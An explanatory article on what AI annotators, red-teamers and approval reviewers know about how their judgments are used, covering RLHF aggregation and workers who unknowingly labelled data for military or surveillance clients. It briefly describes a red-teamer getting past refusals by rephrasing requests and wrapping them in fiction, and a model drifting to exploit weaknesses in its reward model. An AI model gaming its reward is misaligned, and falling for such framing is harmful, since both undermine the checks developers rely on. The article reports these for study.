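# What human raters and reviewers need to know about how their judgments will be used

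## Who judges AI systems and where their judgments go

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. At that stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Developers then use human judgments to steer the model towards answers that people find helpful and safe, to look for faults, and to decide whether to approve the model or an action it proposes.

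The people who make these judgments often know little about how they will be used. A worker who prefers one answer to another may not know whether the choice will train a model, score it or go unused. Researchers disagree about whether this lack of knowledge makes the judgments worse, and whether it makes the people less responsible for them. Few experiments have tested this on professional AI raters, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as forensic science and auditing.

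### Three roles

Annotators, also called labelers, raters or data workers, are paid to label data or compare AI outputs. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such job from leaked documents. OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors who pick tasks from a dashboard. For each task, the contractor reads a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. OpenAI aims to improve the replies, for instance by making them less flattering.

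A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find its faults. Suppose a developer gives a red-teamer access to an unreleased chatbot and one kind of harm to look for, such as instructions for breaking into a company's network. The red-teamer writes requests, rephrases the ones the chatbot refuses, wraps some in a fictional story, and records each attempt that worked and how serious they judge it to be. The developer may turn that record into training examples, include it in a test report, treat it as grounds for delaying the release, or do nothing with it. A red-teamer from outside the company can find it hard to learn which. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they never disclose much of this. The report is mainly concerned with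 policymakers, but outside testers can lack the same information.

An approval reviewer is a person whose sign-off lets a release, a decision or an AI system's action go ahead. Examples include an executive who clears a model for launch and a programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software. The tool's original default settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls purposefully conservative, required the user to approve every file change and system command. In August 2026 Anthropic switched the default on several plans to automatic approval, for reasons set out in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users on those plans now review each action by hand only if they change the setting.

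When the programmer clicks "approve", the command runs at once. An annotator's comparison has much further to go.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that people preferred. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. The developer then combines different annotators' rankings, a step called aggregation. Next, the developer uses the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

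Companies publish little about how they collect the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the most opaque parts of the process. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the fullest public accounts. It includes more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, along with the guidelines and the aggregation rule.

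*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a comparison of two answers taken from another public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. The first answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The second names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The person who compared them preferred the second. Suppose the same pair had gone through NVIDIA's procedure.

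The annotator sees the question and both answers, and knows from the guidelines that two different AI models wrote them, but not which two. After rating each answer on five scales, including correctness and verbosity, the annotator picks one of seven options: the first or the second answer is slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid. The annotator then explains the choice in a sentence or two. If the answers seem tied, the annotator should mark the shorter one as slightly better, so a tie is recorded with the same number as a real but mild preference for the shorter answer.

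Annotators do not see how their judgments are combined. Three to five annotators judge each pair of answers independently, and NVIDIA records their choices as numbers from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, NVIDIA keeps the three numbers that agree most, +2, +2 and +1, and rounds their average to +2. The two annotators who preferred the first answer have no influence on the final label. Majority voting, a common alternative, also discards the minority's labels (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, 2024). Such rules rest on an assumption that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) spells out: for any two answers there is one stable probability that people prefer the first, and disagreement between raters is noise around it.

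Under NVIDIA's rule, a single vote for "neither response is valid" removes the pair from the dataset, however the other annotators voted. A mild preference can have no effect. If three annotators answer +1, +1 and −1, the average rounds to zero, and NVIDIA leaves the pair out when it trains the reward model. The published guidelines explain when to choose each option but not what effect the choice has.

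To build the reward model, Wang and colleagues took an existing language model and added a layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the rewards of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that people will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

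Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every reward would change nothing, so only the differences matter. The label on the South African pair therefore shows that the Ramaphosa answer beat the Zuma answer, but not whether it was good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, since every answer on the screen may be wrong.

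Training also discards the annotator's reasons, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a written explanation. The Ramaphosa answer is right, but it is also longer and more cautious than the other answer, and training may raise the reward for any of these features. Developers differ in whether they use the strength of a preference. Lambert reports that annotators in early work at Anthropic had an eight-point scale, but the training of the reward model used only which answer had won. Wang and colleagues use a version of the formula that gives stronger preferences more weight. An annotator choosing between "better" and "much better" cannot tell from the screen whether the difference will count.

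In the last step, the language model writes several new answers to each prompt (four, at NVIDIA), the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The original annotators play no part in this step, but their comparison about South Africa now has a very small influence on answers to unrelated questions. Some developers use methods such as direct preference optimization, which skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, though annotators see no more of the process.

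Even the developer may not know where a label will end up. Lambert describes contracts under which vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early ones. Data worth millions of dollars probably never reaches a final model. He also says the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is not public. NVIDIA's annotators consented, through the vendors who hired them, to their data being used to train models. NVIDIA then released the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, including commercially, so nobody could have given those annotators a complete list of uses.

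### Item context and knowledge of use

Annotators can lack two kinds of information, which Fleisig and colleagues discuss together as task context. One is item context, which is information about the thing being judged, such as who wrote a text or what came before it in a conversation. Cox found that OpenAI's contractors sometimes see, along with a prompt, a summary of the same user's past requests to ChatGPT and in some cases where the user may live, but never a username. In longer conversations, NVIDIA replaced the chatbot's earlier turns with text from other models, and its annotators saw only the replacements.

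Knowledge of use is information about what someone will do with a judgment. Two annotators can read the same insult with the same item context, the conversation above it, but have different beliefs about use. One believes a researcher is counting insults, while the other believes a company will suspend the writer's account.

The line between facts about the item and facts about how the judgment will be used is sometimes blurred, because the wording of a question can reveal the use. Coyne distinguishes three models of annotation, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority. He contrasts asking whether an output is offensive with asking whether it is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it. The annotator can tell from the second wording what is at stake. When a reviewer is asked to approve a command, the files it will delete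 are part of the item, but whether the approval also covers later commands is a fact about use.

### Six facts about use

A judge can know some facts about use and lack others. Six come up for all three roles:

1. The question the label must answer. A descriptive label answers whether a feature is present, and a normative label whether something breaks a rule. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of an outfit: an annotator may have to decide whether it matches a description, or whether it violates a dress code based on the same description.
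2. The general purpose. The judgment may train a model, test one, or help to decide on a release. NVIDIA's annotators knew this much in outline, from the consent they gave.
3. How the aggregation and the learning system treat the judgment. This includes whether dissent survives, whether the strength of a preference counts, and whether the judge is ever pivotal, meaning that this one judgment alone changes the outcome.
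4. What happens if the judgment is wrong. A mistaken comparison may vanish in an average. A fault that a red-teamer misses may reach the public, and a command that a programmer wrongly approves may destroy work that nobody can recover.
5. Who else checks. An annotator may be one of five people looking at a pair, while a red-teamer may be the only person ever to probe a particular weakness.
6. Who the client is. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, stood between NVIDIA and its annotators. In arrangements like this a worker may hear of the customer only as "the client".

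Some of these facts are much easier to give raters than others. NVIDIA could have explained its aggregation rule in one paragraph of the guidelines. The consequences of an error in a comparison are harder to state, because they depend on what the other annotators chose and what people ask the finished model to do.

### Four ways a judgment can be worse

The claim that ignorance of use makes judgments worse can mean four different things.

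A judge may put in less effort. For example, NVIDIA's annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but one who has stopped caring can skip the search and still fill in every field. Time spent and sources consulted are rough measures of effort.

The judgment may be less accurate, meaning it is wrong more often. Measuring this requires a standard of correctness, so developers commonly compare annotators' labels with labels the developers wrote or with other annotators' labels. Both checks work reasonably well for factual questions, such as a president's name, but less well for questions such as which of two poems is better, where careful people can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

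A careful and accurate judgment may also fit its use poorly because it measures something other than what matters for that use. NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an accepted style. Their labels suit a developer who wants readable software better than one who cares only whether the program gives the right output, and more careful annotation would not change that.

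Finally, the judge may act less responsibly, by giving less thought to the people the judgment affects or being less ready to object, refuse or raise an alarm. OpenAI's instructions ask contractors to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. A contractor who rates such a task without escalating it has failed in this sense, even if the rating is perfect. Whether others may fairly blame a judge who did not know how the judgment would be used is a separate, moral question.

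A judgment can be worse in one of these ways and not in the others. An annotator who misreports a preference to push a model in a favoured direction (strategic reporting) may have worked hard and understood both answers perfectly. Approvals, on the other hand, can be mostly right even when the user is careless. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a user who approved everything unread would have been right nearly every time but would have stopped none of the dangerous commands.

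## What annotators are told about the use of their labels

Annotators usually receive detailed instructions on what to judge and a sentence or two about the purpose. They hear much less about how the developer will process their labels, and many never learn who the client is. Companies publish few of these instructions, so the evidence comes mostly from research papers, leaked documents, surveys and workers' own accounts.

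### The question the label must answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) provides one of the most detailed public examples. It describes about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from models, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on both. They also evaluated the finished models.

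The instructions for that evaluation asked labelers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, should not assume that "the president" means the US president. For most tasks, truth and harmlessness came before helpfulness. A more helpful answer could be preferred only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications or medical advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

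During training, by contrast, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour, and one model writes it while another declines. The labeler should prefer the letter under the training priorities and the refusal under the evaluation priorities. Ouyang and colleagues say that they cared most about truth and harmlessness, but that teaching a model when to refuse raised design problems they left for later. Different applications carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might start turning down innocent requests. A labeler could follow both sets of instructions correctly without knowing that one set of rankings trained the model and the other tested it.

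OpenAI amended its written instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent, and researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. The instructions for a separate test of toxic language show why labelers might have needed the chat room. Labelers had to rate how naturally an output continued a sentence on a scale from 1 to 7, but in one example a score of 2 apparently meant that the output was plausible. A reply in the chat room could clear up such a slip for the whole team. In a later anonymous survey by OpenAI, all 19 labelers who responded agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. The survey did not ask whether they knew what OpenAI would do with their work.

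OpenAI at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A toxic sentence could do harm in a chatbot but help someone who was training a system to detect toxicity. OpenAI could not easily tell labelers how the outputs would be used, since the prompts came from customers trying out its models on a test page rather than from finished products. It replaced the question with narrower ones that labelers could answer without knowing the use, such as whether an output contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

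### The general purpose

OpenAI began its instructions for the toxicity test by telling labelers that it wanted to evaluate how good its models were at generating non-toxic text. The excerpt it printed from its main evaluation instructions has no such statement, although labelers may have learned the purpose during onboarding. OpenAI was more explicit with its customers. Whenever they used an InstructGPT model on the test page, they saw a notice that their data could help train further models.

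Recent statements of purpose are just as short. For *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Each participant read 50 conversations and chose the best and worst of four AI answers to each. The task text listed six criteria, including accuracy and creativity, and advised that refusing a harmful request is generally better than complying. Its only statement of purpose was "Your judgment will help improve AI systems."

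That was true in a loose sense. The researchers had built a model whose better answers were full of the word "AI", to test whether training on preferences would amplify a quirk that nobody wanted. They took the training preferences from another model, GPT-4.1, and used the human choices to check that people would judge the same way. In 36% of cases the participants' best answer had the quirk and their worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. A participant who read the task text might reasonably have expected to be training a model. A fuller explanation could have spoiled the check, because participants who knew about the quirk would have looked out for it.

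The consent that NVIDIA's annotators gave was a little more specific, since it at least mentioned training models.

Many workers would like to know more about the purpose of the questions they are asked. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers dropped 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. Workers often reported confusion about tasks that asked for subjective ratings or for the sentiment of a text. Asked what extra information would have helped with such questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% chose context, and 34.9% chose the platform that would use the annotations.

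The data from Huang and colleagues indicate that workers think explaining the downstream use would help them produce good annotations. The researchers suggest that it does help significantly, but they did not compare labels from informed and uninformed workers. The figures also concern confusing tasks, so they provide little evidence about questions that are already clear.

Workers who aren't told the purpose of their work still form beliefs about it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 Communications Workers of America report produced by the union's branch for Google workers and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed they were training it to replace themselves. More than half were concerned about surveillance, and 47% about the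 use of AI to suppress free speech.

These figures measure beliefs and worries about AI in general, not how many workers knew the purpose of the task in front of them. People with complaints about the job may also have been more eager to answer a union's survey. Some raters clearly know which product they work on. For example, Kirn Gill II, whom the Communications Workers of America quotes, rates the quality of search results for Google.

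### What happens to a label, and to a wrong one

In 2022, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs could give the reward model 36 comparisons. OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark a tie when two outputs seemed similar in quality, then left tied pairs out of the reward model's training. A labeler who often marked ties would therefore have had less influence on the model than one who never did. The instructions printed in OpenAI's paper don't include the splitting into pairs or the exclusion of ties.

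Other developers handle close calls differently. NVIDIA's rule turned a tie into a mild preference for the shorter answer. The Prolific participants had to name a best and a worst answer, and their task text didn't cover ties. An annotator who moved between these three projects would have to learn a new procedure each time, and could not tell from any of them how a close call affects the finished data.

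Instructions sometimes discuss harm, but usually the harm an output might do. OpenAI asked its labelers to consider which of two flawed outputs was more likely to hurt end users, meaning the people the task would affect most in the real world. This explained why a dangerous answer is bad, but not whether one mistaken ranking would make the model more dangerous or have little effect among thousands of others.

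Workers tend to know much more about how an error will affect them than about how their labels will be used. On Mechanical Turk, requesters (the people who post tasks) can reject work and refuse to pay for it, and many accept only workers with very high approval rates. Huang and colleagues found that workers worried about their approval rates and resented rejections that came without an explanation. Workers therefore have a reason to guess which answer the requester will accept, even if another answer would be more useful for the eventual model.

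Annotators also hear little about who else checks their work. The OpenAI instructions that Cox reported in 2026 at least give contractors a way to raise safety concerns, which the Prolific text lacks. Knowing whether someone else will catch a mistake matters most to people who are hurried or unsure, as many annotators are. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

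### Clients that workers discovered late

Of the facts annotators are not told, the client's identity has caused the most public controversy. In several cases, workers learned only afterwards that their labels had been, or might have been, used for a military or a surveillance system.

The most firmly established case of annotators not knowing how their labels would be used is Project Maven, in which the Pentagon developed AI to help Air Force analysts sort drone footage. Google worked on the project and in October 2017 hired Figure Eight, a company that distributes small tasks to online workers, to get images labelled. The Intercept (2019) reported that some of these workers were helping to build the Pentagon's drone capability without knowing it, and that some sites in the industry paid as little as $1 an hour. According to AI Business (2019), a Figure Eight account executive had confirmed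 the project in an interview the previous September and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. AI Business described this as common practice in the industry.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that gig workers in Africa had helped train AI that the Russian government used to identify and target protesters. They worked through Toloka, a formerly Russian-owned platform for small tasks. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one expert told the reporters that Moscow had 178,000 surveillance cameras and that facial recognition was being used there for "preventive detentions" meant to discourage future protest. *Toloka gig workers train AIs* (2024) reports that five past and present African freelancers on Toloka later said they had not known what their work was for, and that some were shocked to hear of the possible link. One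 of them, a South African called Laura, had earned about $7 in two months on tasks from unnamed "clients".

In February 2026 the same Bureau published an investigation of Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers around the world to produce AI training data. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) identifies contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. One, for $145,000, involved language data and mentioned the Rivet Joint, a plane that intercepts communications. Two others mentioned Somali. Appen did not tell its gig workers that they might be working for the US military.

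One of those workers, identified by the pseudonym Ismail, left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali audio for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings were fragments, some only two minutes long and some from public meetings. If he made a mistake, the work came back to him. The platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were for, but they never worked it out.

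Ismail may have been helping a military that was fighting in the country he had fled, but the reporters could not connect his transcriptions to any defence contract. They also could not find out whether the Air Force had used Appen's data to process intercepted messages, test new equipment or train a plane's crew. Appen did not respond to their questions.

All nine former Appen managers interviewed by the reporters said the details of military projects were closely guarded. One, who ran teams of Somali workers, understood the technical aims but did not always know why a client wanted the data. He generally thought of the military work as peaceful, but one project made him feel "part of a war somewhere". He asked about it and could not get further answers. Even a supervisor who wants to be honest with annotators may not know how their labels will be used.

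In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes working out for herself how her labels might be used. She labelled satellite and aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a requester called GeoHIVE. A trained geologist, she enjoyed marking whales, nesting cranes and Galapagos tortoises. Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on the platform, she got tasks that involved marking border crossings in an unnamed desert, and the examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks. She completed a few, then stopped because she feared that someone would use the labels to catch people.

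She and other workers then looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite imagery company with contracts from the US defence and homeland security departments. Kauffman accepts that her labels may have gone to a harmless project. She bases her suspicion on the content of the task and Maxar's other business, which is weaker evidence than the confirmation in the Maven case. Her account still shows how a worker can infer what labels are for from a change in a requester's questions, after years of tasks that had raised no concern.

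She proposes letting workers opt out of projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already match workers to tasks by asking about their devices and tastes, and can exclude someone for not owning an iPhone, so she thinks they could also let workers tick a box to avoid military work. A firm would not have to name the client, but it would have to know enough about the use to classify each project. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labellers Association, wants firms to disclose both the client and the purpose, since workers cannot knowingly agree to an undisclosed use. She told the Bureau's reporters, in the story that the Pulitzer Center carried, that people who find out later go on blaming themselves.

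### Why firms withhold the purpose or the client

Confidentiality is the most visible reason annotators are told little about how their labels will be used. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* says that projects often carry only a nickname or a brief description, and that workers must often sign an agreement not to discuss a task outside the platform. It suggests that disclosure could also hurt business, because customers might object if they realised that a worker in Kenya could watch the videos from their smart glasses or read what they tell a chatbot. Reporters writing for GIJN about Mindrift, a Toloka subsidiary whose workers correct chatbots' answers, concluded that the opacity was "by design". These are outsiders' interpretations of the firms' motives, and the firms may disagree.

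Military clients have their own reasons for secrecy, and Kauffman acknowledges that classified work requires it. When the Bureau's reporters sent freedom of information requests about Appen to several US military units, one replied with 720 pages, all blacked out.

In other cases, the firm may not know the use when workers label the data. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text data and sold it to companies developing language software, so a transcriber could finish transcribing a recording before a buyer had asked for it. Such a firm could still tell workers what kinds of customers it sells to, including whether armed forces are among them.

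Developers also withhold facts that might bias a judgment. NVIDIA did not tell annotators which models had written the answers, and Hahm and colleagues' check depended on participants not knowing about the planted quirk. Avoiding bias is a weaker reason to withhold a client's identity. Ismail would probably have transcribed a muffled sentence just as accurately if he had known who the client was, though he might have refused to transcribe it at all.

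Explanations take time to write and keep up to date, and labelling projects change quickly. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes how the students behind WellLabeled, a 2024 project at Stanford University, encountered this difficulty when they met representatives of Scale AI and of Turkopticon, an organisation run by Mechanical Turk workers. The students found that annotation goes through many rounds and depends on supply chains that even AI researchers do not always fully understand. Zach Robertson, who started the project, also took a job writing difficult questions to test ChatGPT, for which he earned $100 an hour and knew that he was working for OpenAI. Turkopticon told the group about a worker who, by contrast, unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent.

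WellLabeled recommended telling workers at the start what an assignment involves and letting them move to less disturbing projects. These measures would have helped the worker who saw the images of suicide, but not Ismail, who knew exactly what his assignment involved and wanted to know who it was for.

Nobody has good figures on how often annotators know what their labels will be used for. Even academic researchers, who rarely have a client to protect, publish little about what they tell annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the correct answers about as often as human readers agreed with each other. The papers released the annotation guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and described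 any annotator training for 18.7%.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that an unreported practice may still have taken place. They warn that their search favoured papers that emphasise human annotation, so the true reporting rates may be lower. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model left out more than papers that used them to build a dataset. The audit recorded what the researchers wanted the labels for, but had no category for whether the annotators knew.

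## Three views of what judges should know

The workers who labelled images for Project Maven did not know that they were helping the Pentagon, and NVIDIA's annotators did not know which models had written the answers they were judging. Many people who think the Maven workers deserved to know would be happy to keep the models' identities from NVIDIA's annotators.

Most recommendations about what judges should know follow one of three views. Some would tell judges how others will use their judgments. Some would withhold at least part of that information to protect the judgment. Others think judges need authority more than information, because a judge who cannot refuse, object or take more time can do little with what they learn.

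### Inform them

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the more detailed accounts of what dataset makers owe the people who label their data. It lists questions for developers who hire online workers. Developers record how they worded the task, how they chose the annotators and the platform, how they turned individual answers into labels, and what they will do with the dataset afterwards.

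The researchers illustrate the framework with an imaginary project. A team wants ratings of how toxic 20,000 tweets are, for academic research on content moderation. It pays annotators $6.25 for each batch of 40 tweets, enough for them to earn at least $25 an hour, and clearly explains the ultimate purpose of the work. The team hopes that both the pay and the explanation will encourage thoughtful answers. Annotators who know that their ratings may help protect people from harassment have a reason to keep reading carefully through the whole batch.

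*The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) makes a similar suggestion based on survey research. People who answer long surveys often take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option. The paper proposes that labelers who keep giving the same answer could get a reminder of the task's importance. This is an idea for future experiments, and the tweet project never took place, so neither source shows that knowing the purpose makes labelers more careful.

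Supporters of informing judges also argue that the right answer can depend on how it will be used. Díaz and colleagues want developers to design each task around the dataset's purpose and downstream uses rather than convenience. Annotators should draw on their own experience for some datasets, but developers may want them to set it aside for others, such as a record of how a platform's written policy applies. Suppose a woman who has received threats online sees a tweet that says "I know where you park". She could reasonably call it toxic for a dataset about how targets of harassment see such messages, but acceptable for one about a policy that bans only explicit threats.

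Without an explanation, an annotator has to guess what the requester wants. Díaz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, which found that workers tend to regard requesters as better informed, since requesters supply both the data and the list of possible labels. In ambiguous cases, workers try to judge as the requester would, often with little knowledge of the requester's goals. Clear instructions could remove some of this guesswork without mentioning the purpose, but they never cover every case. An annotator who knows the purpose can reason from it in cases the instructions don't cover.

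A third argument is that people cannot be accountable for uses of their work that they don't know about. An annotator who marks footpaths in a desert, for example, cannot warn that people using the labels would mistake shepherds for smugglers unless the annotator knows that the labels will be used to find smugglers. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses people, but a company that hides how a label will be used is in a poor position to ask its annotators to take responsibility for that use.

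### Consent and the right to refuse

The argument from consent would hold even if informed annotators worked no harder and no better, which would defeat the arguments from motivation and accuracy. People are entitled to refuse work they object to, and when they agree to a task, they agree to it as they understand it. Some people object to a task only because of its use. Krystal Kauffman had no objection to labelling aerial images until she suspected that someone would use her labels to catch people at a border. A requester who hides such a use therefore makes a choice that belongs to the worker.

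Research ethics already contains a version of this principle. Scientists who study people normally have to tell them what the study involves, explain the risks, and let them leave. Annotators may do nearly identical tasks on the same websites as study participants, but they can miss out on these protections because they are hired as workers. Yang, Strippel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Data Work*, reviewed the ethical codes of scientific associations and found that few mention the use of these websites. The code of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tells researchers who hire crowdworkers to respect the local minimum wage. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery calls for attention to workers' safety and dignity but never mentions data workers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of a study of data work in AI research, also sees a need for more meaningful governance.

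Díaz and colleagues apply several of the protections to annotation. They say annotators may need information to decide whether to accept a task, including any risk of psychological harm and, especially if the developer collects personal details, how it will store and publish the data. They ask developers whether annotators knew how the dataset would be released, whether they will hear about later changes, and whether they can withdraw their answers.

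In the imaginary project, the team warns annotators about hate speech and tells them before they start that it will publish the ratings for research. Annotators can sign up for emails about later releases and can stop at any point. The team also tells them that they cannot take back their answers, because it deliberately keeps no link between people and their responses.

A developer could complete the framework honestly and still leave annotators uninformed, since "no" is a valid answer to every question about what annotators knew. *Locating Risk* (2025), which examines how task designers tell workers about the risks of tasks such as labelling violent content, criticises CrowdWorkSheets and similar schemes for focusing on documenting models and datasets. If Appen had filled in the framework for the Somali recordings that Ismail transcribed, a buyer could have read how workers made the transcripts,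 but Ismail would have learned nothing unless Appen had also shown him the answers.

Industry guidance covers pay and communication more than how judgments will be used. The Partnership on AI (2022), a coalition of more than 100 institutions including Google and Meta, lists five guidelines on data work for AI practitioners. As Yang and colleagues summarise them, practitioners should pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, provide instructions and training that workers have checked, and set up ways for workers and practitioners to communicate. The Partnership on AI says DeepMind helped develop the guidelines and adopted them across the organisation. Workers must have clear ways to ask questions and report concerns, so an annotator could ask who the client is, but none of the five headings gives the annotator a right to an answer.

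The workers' group Turkopticon comes closer to such a right. Its guidelines, which Yang and colleagues also describe, call for transparency about who requesters are, so that workers can hold them accountable.

One objection to the argument from consent is that most workers have no right to know how their work will be used. A steelworker seldom learns whether the steel will go into a bridge or a tank, and few people think this makes the job illegitimate. A supporter could reply that annotators contribute their judgment, which is more personal than steel, or that steelworkers should know too. Still, the comparison suggests that the duty to disclose is strongest for uses that many people refuse on principle, such as weapons and surveillance, and weaker for ordinary commercial products.

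Another objection is that developers cannot list uses they do not foresee. NVIDIA, for example, released its comparisons under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. But a developer can limit future uses and tell annotators the limits. In the project that Díaz and colleagues imagine, anyone who wants the data must give their affiliation and intended use, and the team assesses each request. Kauffman's opt-out would likewise require a promise about a category of use rather than a complete list of uses.

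The argument from consent justifies disclosing fewer facts than the argument from accuracy. Workers refuse jobs because of the purpose or the client, but hardly any would quit over a detail like NVIDIA's rule for rounding averages. Consent also has to come before the work starts, and people can agree in advance to go without some details. Volunteers in drug trials, for example, agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

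### Keep them blind

Supporters of blinding argue that a judge should report what is there and leave the people responsible for the decision to weigh the consequences. Forensic laboratories apply the same idea when they withhold details of a police investigation from examiners comparing fingerprints.

Suppose two annotators both think a post is an insult, and both know that the company will suspend the writer. One thinks a suspension is fair and labels the post an insult. The other thinks it is too harsh and labels the post harmless. The company can't separate their opinions of the post from their opinions of the penalty. If it later replaces suspensions with warnings, the second label no longer reflects even what its annotator thinks should happen. If both annotators had simply reported that the post was an insult, their labels would be useful under either policy.

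The annotator who softened the label also made a decision that the company had given to someone else. Others can challenge a manager who says suspensions are too harsh, but not an annotator who hides that objection in a label. Even a well-meaning annotator may know too little to make the decision, since they see one post while the manager can see how often the writer has insulted people before.

Some researchers follow this approach when they hire annotators. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked 78 Mechanical Turk workers to judge a chat partner's replies to people looking for films to watch. The researchers were investigating how much of the earlier conversation annotators need to see, but they did not tell the workers this, to prevent bias. A worker who knew might have paid unusual attention to the missing parts of the conversation.

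The experiment also shows that raters can be given context about an item without being told how their judgments will be used. Siro and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa for whether a reply was relevant rose from 0.53 when raters saw no earlier conversation to 0.70 when they saw all of it. Kappa for whether the reply was useful fell from 0.64 to 0.56, so more context did not always improve agreement. The researchers withheld the purpose from every rater, so their results cannot show whether doing so reduced bias.

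Even true and relevant knowledge can distort a judge's report. Díaz and colleagues cite work by Aroyo and Welty in which annotators marked whether a passage expressed a medical relationship, such as a drug treating a disease. Medical experts wrongly marked relationships more often than non-experts did, because they read relationships they already knew to be true into texts that did not express them. The experts' extra knowledge was about medicine, not how the labels would be used, but supporters of blinding worry about the same kind of error.

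Opinions may be particularly easy to influence. According to Eckman and colleagues, people who answer survey questions often lack a fixed opinion and form one on the spot, partly from cues in the wording or the previous question. Annotators deciding which of two replies is more helpful may do the same. If they were told "we want to make the chatbot less flattering", they could take that as another cue and see flattery in replies that are merely polite.

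This case for blinding holds only if someone who knows the use makes the final decision and the judge's question has an answer that does not depend on the use. OpenAI tried to meet the second condition when it replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violence. The case for blinding also justifies withholding only information that could bias the judgment. It gives little support to the secrecy around Project Maven, because workers could have outlined the same objects in the images even if they had known that the client was the Pentagon.

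### Authority first

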